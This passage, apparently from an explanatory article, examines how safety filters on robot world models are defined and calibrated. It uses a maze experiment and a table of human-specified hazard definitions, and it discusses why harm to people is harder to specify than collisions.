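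Mootz, Amani and Akhavian made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of a block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The world model's latent state retained almost no information about the block, and the filter on that state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. It rejected the push in both scenes for 484 pairs, blocking a safe action in each pair, and accepted it in both for the other 116, allowing a collision in each.

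Guarantees of this kind are averages over all hazards. This filter met its 2% target overall while accepting 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, because most hazards involved walls, which the filter could handle. A household robot's filter could meet a similar overall target by handling furniture well and still miss most of the rarer hazards involving a small child. The remedy in the maze was a separate encoder, which can recover information the world model drops but not information missing from the camera images. These results come from one environment, and the calibration used random actions instead of the planner's.

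### What people had to supply

None of these systems learned from prediction alone what counts as unsafe. People supplied a definition each time, usually as labels and a number.

| Test | What people labeled or measured | What counted as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| AnySafe, sweeping | Positions of objects in images | Objects too close to their positions in the user's photograph |
| JEPA-Shield, parking | Vehicle motion and a map of unsafe areas | Touching an obstacle, leaving the workspace or jackknifing |
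| Pixels to Proofs, Cube | Simulated images with known gripper height | Gripper above 9 cm |
| Maze with a block | Contacts in simulation | A contact during the action or while braking |
| Wax | Infrared brightness | Average temperature above 72 °C |
| Rice | Visible grains | More than 5 grains spilled |

People also chose the allowed miss rates and trained a decoder or classifier to connect each definition to the latent state. The definitions have an advantage over goal-image energy because they are easy to read and dispute. For example, someone can ask why the limit is 5 grains or check a decoded position with a tape measure.

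Collision is one of the easiest harms to specify this way. Contact is binary and usually visible from an overhead camera, and a simulator can label it automatically in every frame. A collision also tends to happen within a few seconds of the action that causes it, so a planner can predict it over a short horizon, and braking can often prevent it.

Harm to people is much harder to define. The same grip on a wrist can be a nurse taking a pulse or someone preventing a patient from leaving. Fear and humiliation may barely show in an image, and the wrong medicine may have no visible effect for hours. Braking can also be unsafe, for example when a robot is halfway through lifting someone out of bed. A trained detector for harm would face the problems Byrnes described for joy.

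Calibration is also difficult in practice because the maze filter sets its threshold from examples of hazards. It needs at least 49 examples to guarantee a 2% miss rate, and 999 to guarantee 0.1%. Engineers can simulate a thousand collisions with a wall, but they can't ethically record a thousand injuries, and a simulated person may not react like a real one. JEPA-Shield avoids this problem by calibrating errors in motion, which requires only ordinary safe driving, but this works only because its constraints are already geometric.

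Designers can use physical limits as substitutes, such as a maximum force or a minimum distance from a person. These limits are useful because they rule out some serious injuries and anyone can check them, but they also prevent robots from doing some tasks people want them to do. A robot that must always stay a meter away from people can't help anyone out of a chair, and a designer who relaxes the limit for that task must specify which kinds of contact are allowed.
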